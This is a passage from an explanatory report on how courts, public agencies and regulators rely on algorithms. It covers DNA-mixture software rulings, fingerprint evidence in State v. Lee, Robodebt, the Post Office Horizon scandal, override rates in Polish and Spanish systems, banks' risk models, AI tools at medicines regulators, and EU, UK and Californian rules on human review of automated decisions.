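Few courts have rejected a program outright. In *United States v. Gissantaner*, a federal case in Michigan, STRmix had linked the defendant to DNA from the grip of a gun. District Judge Neff excluded the result as unreliable, but the Sixth Circuit reversed that decision in 2021, emphasising that false inclusions become rarer as the likelihood ratio rises. New Jersey's appeals court rejected FST in *State v. Rochat* (2022), when the state still used the Frye test in criminal cases.

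Most other exclusions concern what a laboratory did with a particular sample. Lemieux describes one of them, *United States v. Ortiz*, in which the defendant accepted that STRmix was a sound method. Judge King (2025) explains the second, *State of Minnesota v. Exavier Lloyd Porter*, which concerned a drive-by shooting. The third, *United States v. Johnston*, concerned a comforter that six relatives had used.

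| Case | Sample | Main reason for excluding the result |
|---|---|---|
| *Ortiz* (2024) | Gun with DNA from probably five people, possibly six | STRmix was suitable for no more than five |
| *Porter* (2024) | Gun with DNA from an estimated five people | The laboratory's validation did not support its interpretation |
| *Johnston* (2025) | Comforter used by six biological relatives | The laboratory had gaps in its capability and lacked necessary facts about the case |

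In *Porter*, the accredited state laboratory reported a ratio above 100 billion. Its technical leader testified that the laboratory had validated STRmix for up to five contributors. The defence's expert, Cynthia Cale, compared the laboratory's validation studies with national guidelines and doubted that they supported the analysis of this mixture. King compared accreditation to restaurant hygiene rules, which protect customers from food poisoning but do not guarantee a good meal. According to Forensic Resources' *State v. Porter Memorandum and Order (MN 2025)* (2026), King excluded the result because the interpretation went beyond what the laboratory had validated.

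A judge can make this kind of check without understanding the mathematics, but needs an expert who can point out how the sample differs from those the laboratory tested. The laboratory must also have recorded where its method starts to fail, and the validation reports that Jin and colleagues examined did not include this information. A further difficulty, shown in *Ortiz*, is that an analyst has to estimate the number of contributors before anyone can say whether the sample is within the limit.

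Two of these judges also asked whether the DNA mattered even if the ratio was right. Nobody in *Johnston* disputed that DNA from the defendant and two others was on their own comforter. NACDL reports that the judge therefore also excluded the result as irrelevant and unfairly prejudicial. In *Porter*, cleaning staff found the gun twelve days after the shooting, in a flat where the mother of one of the defendant's children had lived. King excluded a second result, from the gun's magazine, because it risked unfair prejudice, even though the mixture was simpler. The government appealed the *Johnston* ruling, and the appeal appears to still be pending.

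### Earlier rulings as evidence of reliability

Courts treat earlier rulings that admitted the software as evidence for admitting it again. Judge Lemieux explained that New Jersey law lets a judge find general acceptance from expert testimony, scientific literature or persuasive judicial opinions. He found an "overwhelming trend" towards accepting STRmix and thought it would be reckless to ignore other courts' decisions. He also heard the evidence afresh and said that the earlier rulings did not bind him.

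There is a reasonable case for relying on earlier rulings. A later judge can learn from a ruling that followed a long hearing with experts on both sides which objections failed and why. Hearing the same evidence in every case would also be expensive and could lead to different results for similar defendants.

A large number of rulings can still rest on little independent evidence. The Sixth Circuit listed nine cases that had accepted STRmix. Lemieux quoted that list, then discussed seven of the nine cases again in his own survey. He also mentioned a Michigan ruling that had relied on testimony by John Buckleton, a developer of STRmix who also testified for the prosecution in *Caneiro*. Lemieux cited the unpublished rulings, including this one, only to show how widely courts had discussed the program. But many rulings that draw on the same few witnesses and on one another add little evidence,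 as in Goldman's example of a thousand followers who add little to what their guru said.

FST's history shows the risk of relying on such a record. In *United States v. Jones*, a federal trial judge admitted an FST result, noting that nearly every court to consider the program had found it reliable. The Second Circuit upheld that decision, according to Patterson Belknap's *Second Circuit OKs Use of Now-Defunct DNA Testing Method*. The Sixth Circuit then cited *Jones* in support of STRmix. Those approvals had not revealed FST's data-dropping function.

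Appeals can also make the software's record in court look stronger than it is. In *Jones*, as in *Anderson*, the appeals court asked only whether the trial judge had abused their discretion, so it could have upheld the opposite decision too. By contrast, the Supreme Court of New Jersey held in its second *New Jersey v. Olenowski* decision that appeals courts should decide for themselves whether expert evidence in criminal cases is reliable.

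A long record of favorable rulings can lead a court to decide that no admissibility hearing is needed. Lemieux notes that Delaware's highest court found the evidence for STRmix so extensive that the trial judge had not needed to hold one. In a 2025 case reported by the New York State Courts, prosecutors similarly opposed a hearing because many laboratories and courts had already accepted STRmix. Cybergenetics, the company behind TrueAllele, makes a similar argument in *TrueAllele Reliability Upheld in Over 50 Admissibility Challenges* (2026), which presents the program's history in court as a foundation for the reliability of its results.

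### Fingerprint evidence and State v. Lee

Courts had accepted fingerprint evidence for about a century when New Jersey's Supreme Court reopened the question in June 2026. French Lee had been convicted of burgling a restaurant twice, mainly on fingerprints and security footage. The trial judge admitted the fingerprint evidence without a reliability hearing.

The prosecution defended that decision in the State of New Jersey's *State's Combined Response to Amicus Briefs* (2026), arguing that the consensus among courts "speaks volumes" and that a costly hearing would only re-establish what everyone already knew. Lee's lawyers argued in their *Supplemental Respondent Brief* (2025) that no New Jersey court had ever examined the reliability of fingerprint analysis, and that rulings from other states were no substitute for doing so.

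In *State v. French G. Lee* (Rabner, 2026), the New Jersey Supreme Court unanimously agreed with Lee that the trial judge should have held a hearing on the reliability of fingerprint analysis. Lee had supported his challenge with two national reports that raised questions about the method. The court held that a judge who faces a substantive challenge must assess reliability and cannot rely on a century of acceptance (Ankney, *New Jersey Supreme Court Orders Plenary Hearing Before Special Adjudicator*). It did not overturn the conviction. It appointed a retired judge, Carmen Messano, to hold a full hearing on whether the evidence meets the state's current standard, according to Law360's *NJ Fingerprint Ruling Shows Forensic Reliability Isn't Static*, written by lawyers who took part in the case.

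The court in *Lee* did not find fingerprint evidence unreliable, and its ruling is consistent with *Caneiro*, where the judge held a long hearing. The ruling is more likely to matter for DNA software in later cases. After *Lee*, a defendant who brings serious new evidence about STRmix, such as a newly discovered fault or a critical review of a laboratory's validation, has a strong argument for another hearing, though a New Jersey judge may be tempted to treat *Caneiro* as having settled the software's reliability.

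The New Jersey decision also makes one part of *Anderson* look weaker. The Third Circuit repeatedly compared TrueAllele with fingerprint identification, which it had found reliable in 2004. For example, it reasoned that TrueAllele's analysts have less discretion than fingerprint examiners, so their discretion could not make the program unreliable. This comparison supports TrueAllele only if the court was right about fingerprints. New Jersey's ruling does not bind federal courts, but it shows that another court could still consider the reliability of fingerprint identification an open question.

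### How jurors weigh a likelihood ratio

Courts that admit DNA results usually expect cross-examination to expose any weaknesses, which assumes that jurors can understand a likelihood ratio. Even judges find this difficult. Bove wrote that a "positive" ratio supports the hypothesis that the suspect contributed, but ratios between 0 and 1 are also positive, and they favour the opposite hypothesis. He may have been thinking of the ratio's logarithm, which is positive only when the ratio is above 1. The error didn't matter in this case because the ratio was 11.5 trillion.

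The opinion also repeats a statement from *Gissantaner* that, without considering any other evidence, "it would be unusual" if the sample contained none of the defendant's DNA. The ratio alone doesn't give the probability that the defendant's DNA is in the sample, which also depends on the odds before the test. Anderson's ratio, if correct, is still large enough to support the conclusion. Even if 8 billion people were equally likely to have left the DNA, a ratio of 11.5 trillion would put the odds at about 1,400 to 1 that it was Anderson's. The ratio in *Gissantaner* was 49 million, and the same calculation would put the odds at about 160 to 1 against the DNA being the defendant's, so the conclusion there needed other evidence to reduce the number of possible sources.

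Defence lawyers also complain that jurors struggle to understand likelihood ratios. In *Brief of Amici Curiae The Legal Aid Society*, filed in the *Johnston* appeal, Hausman, Pollock and colleagues (2025) call the ratios "notoriously difficult" for lay people and cite two experiments led by William Thompson. Thompson also wrote about the disagreement between STRmix and TrueAllele.

The results are more mixed than the brief's wording suggests. In the first experiment, published in 2015, 541 people recruited online judged a case with DNA or shoeprint evidence. An expert described the strength of the evidence as a likelihood ratio, as the chance of a random match or in words. With DNA, stronger evidence led to more guilty verdicts in all three formats, and participants gave it about as much weight as they should have according to a statistical model. With shoeprints, stronger evidence led to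 more guilty verdicts only when the expert gave the chance of a random match. Many participants misinterpreted the testimony, for example by taking the statistic as the probability that the suspect was the source.

The second experiment, from 2025, tested whether it helps if the expert explains what a likelihood ratio means. The explanation slightly increased the share of people who gave the evidence the weight the ratio implied, but did not make the prosecutor's fallacy less common.

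People can misstate what a ratio means and still give it reasonable weight, so neither result shows that jurors would convict an innocent person because they misunderstood one. The experiments also tested how people respond to a ratio, not whether they notice that it rests on the wrong number of contributors or an unsuitable sample. Cross-examination is supposed to reveal those problems, and good evidence on whether it does would be more useful to courts than more studies of wording.

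Jurors in the *Caneiro* trial deliberated for less than five hours before convicting the defendant on every count (Lemieux, 2026, *State of New Jersey v. Paul Caneiro*). Jurors do not give reasons, so nobody can tell from the verdict what they made of any particular piece of evidence.

### Proposed Rule 707

In *Anderson* and *Caneiro*, experts explained the software and answered questions about it. Rule 702 applies to the testimony of witnesses, which leaves a gap when a party offers a program's output without an expert. In August 2025, the federal judiciary's rule-makers published a proposed Rule 707 to close this gap. It would apply Rule 702's reliability requirements to machine-generated evidence offered without an expert, provided the evidence would be subject to Rule 702 if a witness presented it. The rule would exempt the output of "simple scientific instruments".

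Supporters wanted to stop parties from avoiding the reliability test by offering machine output without an expert. Some critics thought judges could already deal with the problem under existing rules. Others feared the proposal would encourage this practice, leaving the other side with nobody to cross-examine. It was also unclear which instruments were simple enough to be exempt. A thermometer presumably is, but a modern breath-alcohol device contains software that may be as hard to inspect as a DNA program.

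In June 2026 the proposed Rule 707 went back for further study. It would have changed little in cases like Anderson's, because the government called an expert and the judge had already applied Rule 702. It also would not have given defendants a right to the source code or required testing by people independent of the developer. A judge applying Rule 707 would still have to decide which scientists' opinion of the program counts, without an expert witness to question.

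## Public agencies and regulators that rely on algorithms

A public agency can apply a calculation to hundreds of thousands of people before any outsider looks at it, whereas the defence in a criminal case can at least ask a judge to examine DNA software before prosecutors use its result. Inquiries into two systems that agencies used, in Australia and the UK, show who could have stopped them and why stopping them took years.

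### Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019 the Australian government used an automated system, later nicknamed Robodebt, to reclaim welfare payments it believed people had received by under-reporting their earnings. Benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax office held employers' figures for whole years. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the system divided the annual figure evenly among the fortnights and compared the average with what the person had declared. If the average was higher and the person could not explain why, the system raised a debt.

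Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, lost the job, and then claimed benefits for 13 fortnights while correctly declaring no income. Averaging the earnings over the whole year assigns A$1,000 to each of its 26 fortnights, so the person appears to have hidden A$13,000 while on benefits.

The department had used averaging before, but only in limited circumstances and often with the recipient's agreement. Compliance officers had also examined the file and could ask employers for records. Under Robodebt, according to the royal commission's report as excerpted in Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, recipients had to disprove the averaged figure or face a debt and possibly a 10% penalty. The first plan covered 866,857 possible overpayments, whereas officers had reviewed about 20,000 files for each of the years concerned. A pilot suggested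 that 60% of the planned cases would produce debts that were probably inaccurate.

The Robodebt program correctly carried out a rule that made no sense for people with irregular work and did not comply with social security law. Any official could have followed the arithmetic, so the software was not too complex to oversee. Several people and bodies were in a position to object.

| Who | What they could do | Why this did not stop the scheme |
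|---|---|---|
| Recipients | Contest the debt | They had to prove earnings from as long as five years earlier |
| Benefits staff | Correct a debt or warn managers | Senior managers did not act on warnings, and a whistle-blower said staff could not check results against earlier evidence |
| Department of Social Services | Insist on new legislation | Its officials received a false assurance that the scheme would not use averaging |
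| Cabinet committee | Reject the proposal | The proposal did not mention averaging |
| Ombudsman | Report that the scheme was unlawful | A senior official misled the investigation |
| Appeals tribunal | Reject individual debts | It rejected hundreds, but the government kept averaging |

The Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, had legal advice in November 2014 that averaging "did not accord with legislation", as LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful* reports. The scheme belonged to a separate department, Human Services. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that a manager there deliberately misled Social Services officials about averaging in early 2015. The proposal then went to ministers with a statement that the government would not change how it assessed income.

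The proposal was one of 51 from a single portfolio. Ministers on the committee met for hours at a time over six to eight weeks and worked mainly from summaries by the finance department. As in Aghion and Tirole's model, overload gave real authority to whoever wrote the proposal. The ministers were deferring to their officials more than to an algorithm, and most had no reason to know that the proposal used an algorithm in a controversial way.

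The tribunal's rulings should have been harder to miss. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* reports 431 cases in which the tribunal was not satisfied that a debt based on averaging was accurate, and 114 in which it accepted averaging. The royal commission found that the 114 decisions were made without considering the relevant law. Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, considered that law and ruled five times in 2017 that the method was unlawful.

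Human Services did not appeal against Carney's rulings. An appeal would have moved the dispute to a tier of the tribunal where decisions were public. The department instead accepted each loss, which let it continue the policy while giving up only the individual debt. In 2018 Social Services obtained outside legal advice, which again found averaging impermissible, but the department left the advice in draft. The government abandoned debts based solely on averaging in November 2019, after the Solicitor-General advised that parts of the method were unlawful.

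The government repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts. In June 2026 the Federal Court approved a settlement under which the government will pay a further A$475 million in compensation, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*.

Dishonesty explains only part of this. The royal commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which found that two had engaged in corrupt conduct and four had not. The anti-corruption commission also accepted that some of the staff who designed the scheme honestly thought it was lawful, because they saw no difference in principle between it and the averaging the department already did. It thought competent independent legal advice would very probably have prevented ministers from approving the scheme without new legislation.

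The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that legal advice accompany proposals like Robodebt when they go to Cabinet, and that agencies track and publish important tribunal rulings. It also called for agencies to release the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions so that independent experts could examine them. Releasing the Robodebt formula would have helped, because an outsider could have quickly spotted the problem.

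### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

In 1999 the UK Post Office introduced Horizon, an accounting system built by Fujitsu. It sometimes showed that money was missing from a branch when none was. The Post Office demanded repayment from the subpostmasters who ran the branches, and prosecuted hundreds of them and their staff for theft and fraud. In 2019 the High Court ruled that bugs in Horizon could cause false shortfalls and had done so many times.

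Subpostmasters could dispute a shortfall, but they had little access to the data they needed to find its cause. Fujitsu's engineers knew about faults and could alter branch accounts remotely. The Post Office's investigators and lawyers could have dropped a case or asked Fujitsu for the fault records. But the Post Office was both the supposed victim and the prosecutor, and it had a strong interest in defending the system all its accounts depended on. Judges and juries could have refused to rely on Horizon, but they seldom saw the evidence that would have justified refusing. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021, largely because the Post Office had failed to investigate and disclose Horizon's problems.

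English law made it easier for the prosecution to rely on Horizon. Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone who offered computer evidence in a criminal case to show that the computer was working properly. Parliament then repealed that section (Law Society Gazette, *PO scandal sparks review of computer rules*). Courts have since presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary, according to a Ministry of Justice call for evidence, *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025).

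A defendant can rebut the presumption that a computer is reliable by pointing to a fault. But finding one usually requires records that the other side holds, and a court may not order their release without some sign of a fault. The briefing *Presumption that computers are reliable* argues that defendants often cannot overcome this obstacle when a large institution runs the system, and that the Post Office relied on the presumption in its prosecutions.

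Post Office Scandal's *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers* is more cautious. Its author knows of no case involving a subpostmaster in which anyone quoted the presumption. The presumption could still have influenced those cases, because it affects what prosecutors prepare to prove and what defence lawyers think is worth contesting. But abolishing it might not have saved the subpostmasters if the Post Office had still withheld the fault records.

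Reform has been slow. The ministry worries that requiring prosecutors to prove that every device worked would delay trials, since almost every case now includes some computer evidence. One amendment to the *Victims and Courts Bill*, proposed in the House of Lords, would have restored section 69. A later, narrower version would have abolished the presumption but still admitted computer evidence that nobody challenged or could reasonably challenge. In the remaining cases, the court would have had to be satisfied that the evidence was reliable.

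Baroness Chakrabarti, who had proposed the change, withdrew it on 10 March 2026 after discussions with the minister, leaving the presumption in place. Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records that Lord Arbuthnot, a long-standing supporter of the subpostmasters, understood that the minister wanted to deal with the problem through the Criminal Procedure Rules instead. Arbuthnot noted that France, Germany and India all have stricter requirements for computer evidence and that their criminal courts still function.

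Court rules could require earlier disclosure of fault logs, which might help defendants more than changing the presumption. Baroness Kidron asked in the same debate how people could contest a computer's error without proper access to the system responsible. These disputes continue. Lord Beamish told the Lords, in a speech recorded by Parallel Parliament, that the Post Office was opposing the first appeal over Capture, an earlier accounting program that also had faults.

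### How often officials override

Robodebt gave staff little chance to intervene. Many other public systems only make a recommendation, and agencies often say that the official's right to reject it is a safeguard. Some agencies count how often officials reject recommendations.

Polish job centres used software from 2014 to 2019 to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could receive. The software combined personal details with interview answers. GISWatch reports that each item scored from 0 to 8, and the total set the profile. Clerks could reject the result, but early figures in AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* show that they did so in just under 1% of cases. Most clerks lacked the time to consider decisions in detail and feared trouble with supervisors if an override later looked wrong.

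The low rate did not mean that the profiles were accurate. Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021), in *Are the algorithms misleading?*, concluded that the program failed basic methodological standards. Its data were unreliable, and its designers had misapplied a psychological measurement model and fitted the formula to their prior assumptions rather than to their analysis results.

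The override rate may also understate clerks' influence. HIIG's *Profiling von Arbeitslosen* reports that a question about the main obstacle to finding work had 22 fixed answers. A clerk who chose the answer for an applicant could change the profile without recording an override.

Spanish police use a system called VioGén to estimate the risk that a woman who reports violence by a partner or former partner will suffer it again. An officer fills in a questionnaire, and the resulting risk level determines how closely the police protect her. Officers can raise the level if they think it is too low. Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, an outside audit, says that officers keep the automatic result in 95% of cases and concludes that the decision is effectively left to an algorithm.

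AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* traces that figure to a 2014 study, although officials gave journalists about the same rate in 2024. The auditors had no access to the police database because the Interior Ministry did not accept their offer of a free internal audit. According to a news article in the AI Incident Database, the ministry dismissed their report for relying on 31 interviews when VioGén had made more than five million assessments. The objection to the small number of interviews is fair, but the ministry could have addressed it by giving the auditors access to the data.

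The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024) reports that in a judicial review of 98 killings, VioGén had rated 55 of the women at negligible or low risk. Those ratings were serious failures, but they do not show how well VioGén ranks risk overall. If 85% of all women assessed had one of those two ratings, for example, their 56% share of the killings would be well below their share of cases. As a more direct check, the article reports that about 8% of women rated at negligible risk and 14% of those rated at low risk reported further harm. The system therefore distinguished between the two groups, but "negligible" was a poor description of an 8% risk.

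### What a low override rate can mean

Suppose two agencies use software that is right in 95% of yes/no decisions, and staff in each override 50 decisions out of 1,000. Staff in the first agency override exactly the 50 wrong decisions, which raises accuracy to 100%. Staff in the second pick cases at random. On average, they correct two or three errors and reverse 47 or 48 correct decisions, so accuracy falls to 90.5%. Both agencies would report that staff accept the software's advice 95% of the time.

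An override rate near zero can mean that officials looked at each case and agreed with the software, or that they clicked through without reading. An agency can tell which only if it knows how often staff reject wrong outputs and how often they reject right ones. It can estimate both by having independent reviewers decide a random sample of cases, including accepted ones, without seeing the software's output.

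Officers raise the VioGén risk level less often when they feel overworked, according to an article on the VioGén audit in the AI Incident Database. Overwork does not make a risk score more accurate, so this suggests that some officers accept scores because they lack time to question them. The Polish clerks' fear of their supervisors also suggests that some people accept an algorithm's results for reasons other than accuracy.

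### Child protection and selective agreement

A software fault in Allegheny County let De-Arteaga and colleagues see from the records that hotline workers departed from wrong scores more often than from right ones. The Polish and Spanish figures do not allow this comparison. Polish clerks could also refuse a result, but had neither the time nor the support to do so.

The records cannot show whether the tool made children better off. Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills tested this in their field experiment, *Better Together?*, by randomly varying whether child-protection workers could see a risk score when choosing which reports to investigate. Children later suffered fewer injuries that needed hospital treatment when workers could see the score.

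Workers who saw the scores became better at choosing children at real risk of harm, whatever the algorithm had predicted, so closer obedience to it does not explain the benefit. Notes from their discussions suggest that the score freed them to concentrate on the details of the allegation, which the algorithm did not use. If so, the tool helped because the workers had information that the algorithm lacked, as in Meehl's broken-leg example. An agency that judged the tool by how often staff followed the score would have missed the improvement. The trial took place in one county, so it does not show that the same tool would help overworked staff elsewhere.

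Officials can also follow advice more readily when it suits their prejudices. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, by Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023), reports three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants made a hypothetical personnel decision after receiving a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert. In the first experiment, with 605 people, they followed the algorithm no more than the expert. The result was the same in the second, with 904 people, but participants were more likely to follow advice from either source when it matched a group stereotype.

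The 1,345 civil servants in the third experiment did not favour the algorithm either, and they showed no sign of following stereotypical advice more often. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that a recent scandal had made these civil servants more alert to discrimination. The Dutch tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly by using a risk model that took nationality into account. This explanation is plausible but untested, since the experiment had no comparable group of civil servants from before the scandal. The evidence for selective agreement therefore comes only from members of the public.

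None of the three experiments found that participants deferred more to algorithms than to human experts, which matches the finding that doctors accept wrong advice about as readily from people as from algorithms. These results give only limited reassurance about agencies, because the participants faced no default and no supervisor. An official who gives an algorithm only as much weight as an expert may also still give a bad algorithm far too much.

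### Banks' internal risk models

Regulators sometimes defer to software that belongs to the companies they regulate. Banks have to fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, known as capital, so that they can absorb losses. Capital is expensive, so they generally prefer to hold less of it. Under international rules known as Basel II, which Germany introduced in 2007, banks could calculate how much capital they needed using their own models of how likely borrowers were to default. Supervisors had to approve the models first.

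The case for letting banks measure risk with their own models was similar to the case for deferring to any expert. Banks knew their borrowers better than the supervisor did, and a detailed model should measure risk better than a flat rule. In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Vikrant Vig (2022) examined the result using records of individual German loans. Banks moved their loans to the model-based system in stages, which let the researchers compare loans under the two sets of rules.

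Banks systematically understated risk where their own models set the capital requirement, and did so more when they had more to gain. In a 2016 working-paper version of the study, the models' estimates were 0.5 to 1 percentage point below the actual default rate. Loans made under the model-based system defaulted more often, yet banks held less capital against them. Banks also charged higher interest on these loans, which suggests that they knew about the extra risk and left it out of the figures they gave to the supervisor.

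Testing a model before approving it may not prevent a bank from understating risk, because the incentive to do so begins when the model starts to determine how much capital the bank must hold. A supervisor can compare predictions with later defaults, but defaults are rare in good years, and a bank can blame a bad year on the economy. The supervisor is also less expert than the people who built the model, and may have many models to check at a large bank.

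Regulators have since limited how far they defer. In 2017 the Basel Committee, which sets the international standards, agreed that a bank's models should not reduce its total risk-weighted assets, the figure that determines its capital requirement, below 72.5% of what a standard formula would give. The floor works even if the supervisor cannot find the flaw in a model. But it may require a bank with accurate models and unusually safe loans to hold more capital than it needs.

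### AI at medicines regulators

Medicines regulators have begun to use AI in their own work and to accept evidence produced with its help. In June 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) introduced Elsa, a language model that helps staff read, summarise and write documents. The agency said Elsa could summarise reports of side effects, compare drug labels and speed up reviews of clinical trial plans. By December 2025 more than 70% of staff had used it, and the FDA announced further tools for multi-step tasks. Staff could choose whether to use Elsa and the new tools.

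FDA employees told CNN in July 2025 that Elsa, the agency's language model, sometimes invented studies or misrepresented real ones. The FDA's head of AI acknowledged that Elsa, like other language models, could make such errors. A reviewer can easily catch an invented study by looking it up, but is less likely to notice a side effect the summary left out. Even if a human scientist signs every decision, the summary may have determined what that scientist looked at.

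The European Medicines Agency took a narrower approach with AIM-NASH, a tool that assesses liver biopsies in trials of treatments for MASH, a disease in which fat builds up in the liver and causes inflammation and scarring. Pathologists often disagree about how severe the damage is, so trials usually rely on a panel of them. In March 2025 the agency issued an opinion accepting the use of AIM-NASH's readings in trials if one pathologist verified them. Studies had found that readings made this way varied less than the panel's. It was the agency's first such opinion on an AI-based method. In December 2025 the FDA qualified the tool for use in MASH trials.

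The European opinion covers one fixed version of the tool and one purpose. If the developer changes the model substantially, the agency has to assess it again. This avoids the problem with New York's DNA program, whose developers changed the code after validating it. Elsa, by contrast, can affect many kinds of work, and no single test could show that it is reliable for all of them.

The pathologist's check is less certain to be independent, because a pathologist who sees the tool's reading first may anchor on it, as participants did in the forecasting experiments. Lower variation also does not guarantee greater accuracy, since a tool can make the same mistake every time. But consistent readings are valuable in a trial, where random disagreement can hide a drug's real effect. An error that affects treated and untreated patients equally may do little harm to the comparison.

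### How American courts review an agency's model

People who object to a regulator's model can sometimes challenge it in court. In the United States, a court can set aside an agency's action if it is "arbitrary" or "capricious", but the judge does not decide whether the model is the best available. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court required agencies to consider the relevant data and explain how the facts led to their decision. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. NRDC*, decided the same month, the Court told judges to be most deferential when an agency makes scientific predictions within its own expertise.

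Agencies usually win such cases, but they can lose for several reasons, such as using a model that does not fit the problem. In *Chemical Manufacturers Association v. EPA* (1994), a federal appeals court rejected the Environmental Protection Agency's use of a general air pollution model without having to build a better one. The court found that the agency had not shown a rational connection between the model and how the chemical in question behaved.

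Secrecy can also lead a court to reject an agency's use of a model. In 2007, in *Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association v. FMCSA*, the D.C. Circuit struck down parts of a rule on truck drivers' working hours. The agency had relied on a model of crash risk without giving the public a chance to comment on its method, and had not explained some of the model's crucial steps. Defendants who ask for the source code of DNA software have often had less success, although they have more at stake.

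A third case, *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), shows how hard it can be to judge whether an explanation is adequate. The Supreme Court blocked a plan to reduce air pollution that crosses state borders. The agency had designed the plan for 23 states, but court orders had since removed many of them. By five votes to four, the Court held that the agency had probably failed to explain why its cost calculations would still hold with fewer states, though it did not find an error in the calculations themselves. Justice Barrett wrote in dissent that the calculations did not appear to depend on the number of states.

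The day after *Ohio*, the Court ended Chevron deference, under which judges had since 1984 accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) requires judges to interpret the law for themselves. It does not require them to evaluate technical models for themselves, and the Court noted that review of agencies' policymaking and fact-finding remains deferential. The Court reinforced this in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), telling judges to give agencies substantial deference over the scope and detail of environmental reviews.

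The decision still matters for models because a model can contain an interpretation of the law. If an American agency averaged annual income as Robodebt did, a judge would now decide without deference whether the statute allowed that method of assessing benefits. If the statute allowed estimates, the judge would review the agency's choice of formula much more leniently. Lawyers challenging a model therefore have more reason than before to look for a legal assumption in it, and agencies have a reason to present the same assumption as a technical choice.

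## What the law requires of human review

When American courts review an agency's model, they ask whether the agency justified using it, not whether an official checked each result. Some other laws restrict fully automated decisions, and others specify what a human reviewer must know or be able to do.

### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

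Under guidelines that European data protection authorities adopted in 2018, an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by having an employee merely approve every result. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data.

The law was less clear about cases where one company calculates a score and another acts on it. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled on this in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case after the German credit agency involved. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA told her the score but kept its inputs and their weights secret, and pointed out that lenders made the actual decisions. The lender did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score, so she could have ended up with no explanation from anyone.

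The CJEU held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The CJEU relied on the German court's description of lending practice, in which a poor score nearly always led to a refusal (Verfassungsblog, 2023). Whether scoring counts as an automated decision therefore depends on how the lender uses the score, even if its staff have the power to ignore it.

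The ruling makes token review a weaker defence, but the ruling is hard to apply. The legality of a credit agency's work depends partly on how much weight each lender gives its scores, which the agency may not know. Frequent agreement between a lender's decisions and the scores does not prove that the lender draws strongly on them, since an employee who looked at an applicant's income and debts independently might reach the same answer.

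In a 2025 case involving Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the CJEU held that people are entitled to an understandable explanation of how an automated decision used their data. Providing a complex formula is not enough, and a company that claims trade secrecy must let a court or regulator weigh that claim. Loomis had no such right when he challenged his risk score in Wisconsin.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22. The digital rights network EDRi (2026) objected that the new version would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. A draft from EU governments appeared to drop the change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The governments agreed their negotiating position in October 2026, but the European Parliament had not yet settled its own, as White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. The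 original Article 22 applies until they agree on a new law.

### What counts as human involvement in Britain and California

Britain replaced its version of Article 22 on 5 February 2026. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the change as a move from a general prohibition to a more permissive system with safeguards. Companies can now automate most significant decisions if they tell the people affected and let them respond, contest the result and ask for a human to intervene. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records.

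Under this approach, a human may see only the cases people complain about. That saves a lot of work, but it does not help people who don't realise a decision is wrong or who are too ill to contest it. When UnitedHealth stopped funding patients' care, few of them appealed, although most of those who did were successful.

The Act does not fully define "meaningful". Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* explains that the reviewer must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect and have authority to change it. Checking prescriptions after they have gone to the pharmacy, as in the second phase of Utah's pilot, would not meet that standard. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), consulted on new guidance until 29 May 2026. Its draft impact assessment, ICO (2026), reports evidence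 that organisations apply the idea of meaningful involvement inconsistently.

Similar rules apply to British police and prosecutors. *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), as amended, requires anyone judging whether a human meaningfully reconsidered a decision to consider how far the new conclusion relies on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person. An official who only consults the same score again may therefore fail the test. Ministers can also specify situations that do or do not count as meaningful involvement. They could use this power to raise the standard or to accept a cursory check.

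California's rules are more specific. From 1 January 2027, businesses that use automated technology for significant decisions, such as those about jobs or loans, must notify people, give them information about its use on request and usually let them opt out (Mayer Brown, 2026). The rules apply only if the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A business is exempt if a reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with other relevant information and has authority to change the decision. The National Law Review calls this the "human involvement" exception.

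This is one of the clearest legal definitions of a human check, but it encourages businesses to appoint a reviewer to avoid offering an opt-out. If the review is superficial and nobody enforces the definition, customers get neither a proper review nor the chance to refuse the software.

### The AI Act's duties

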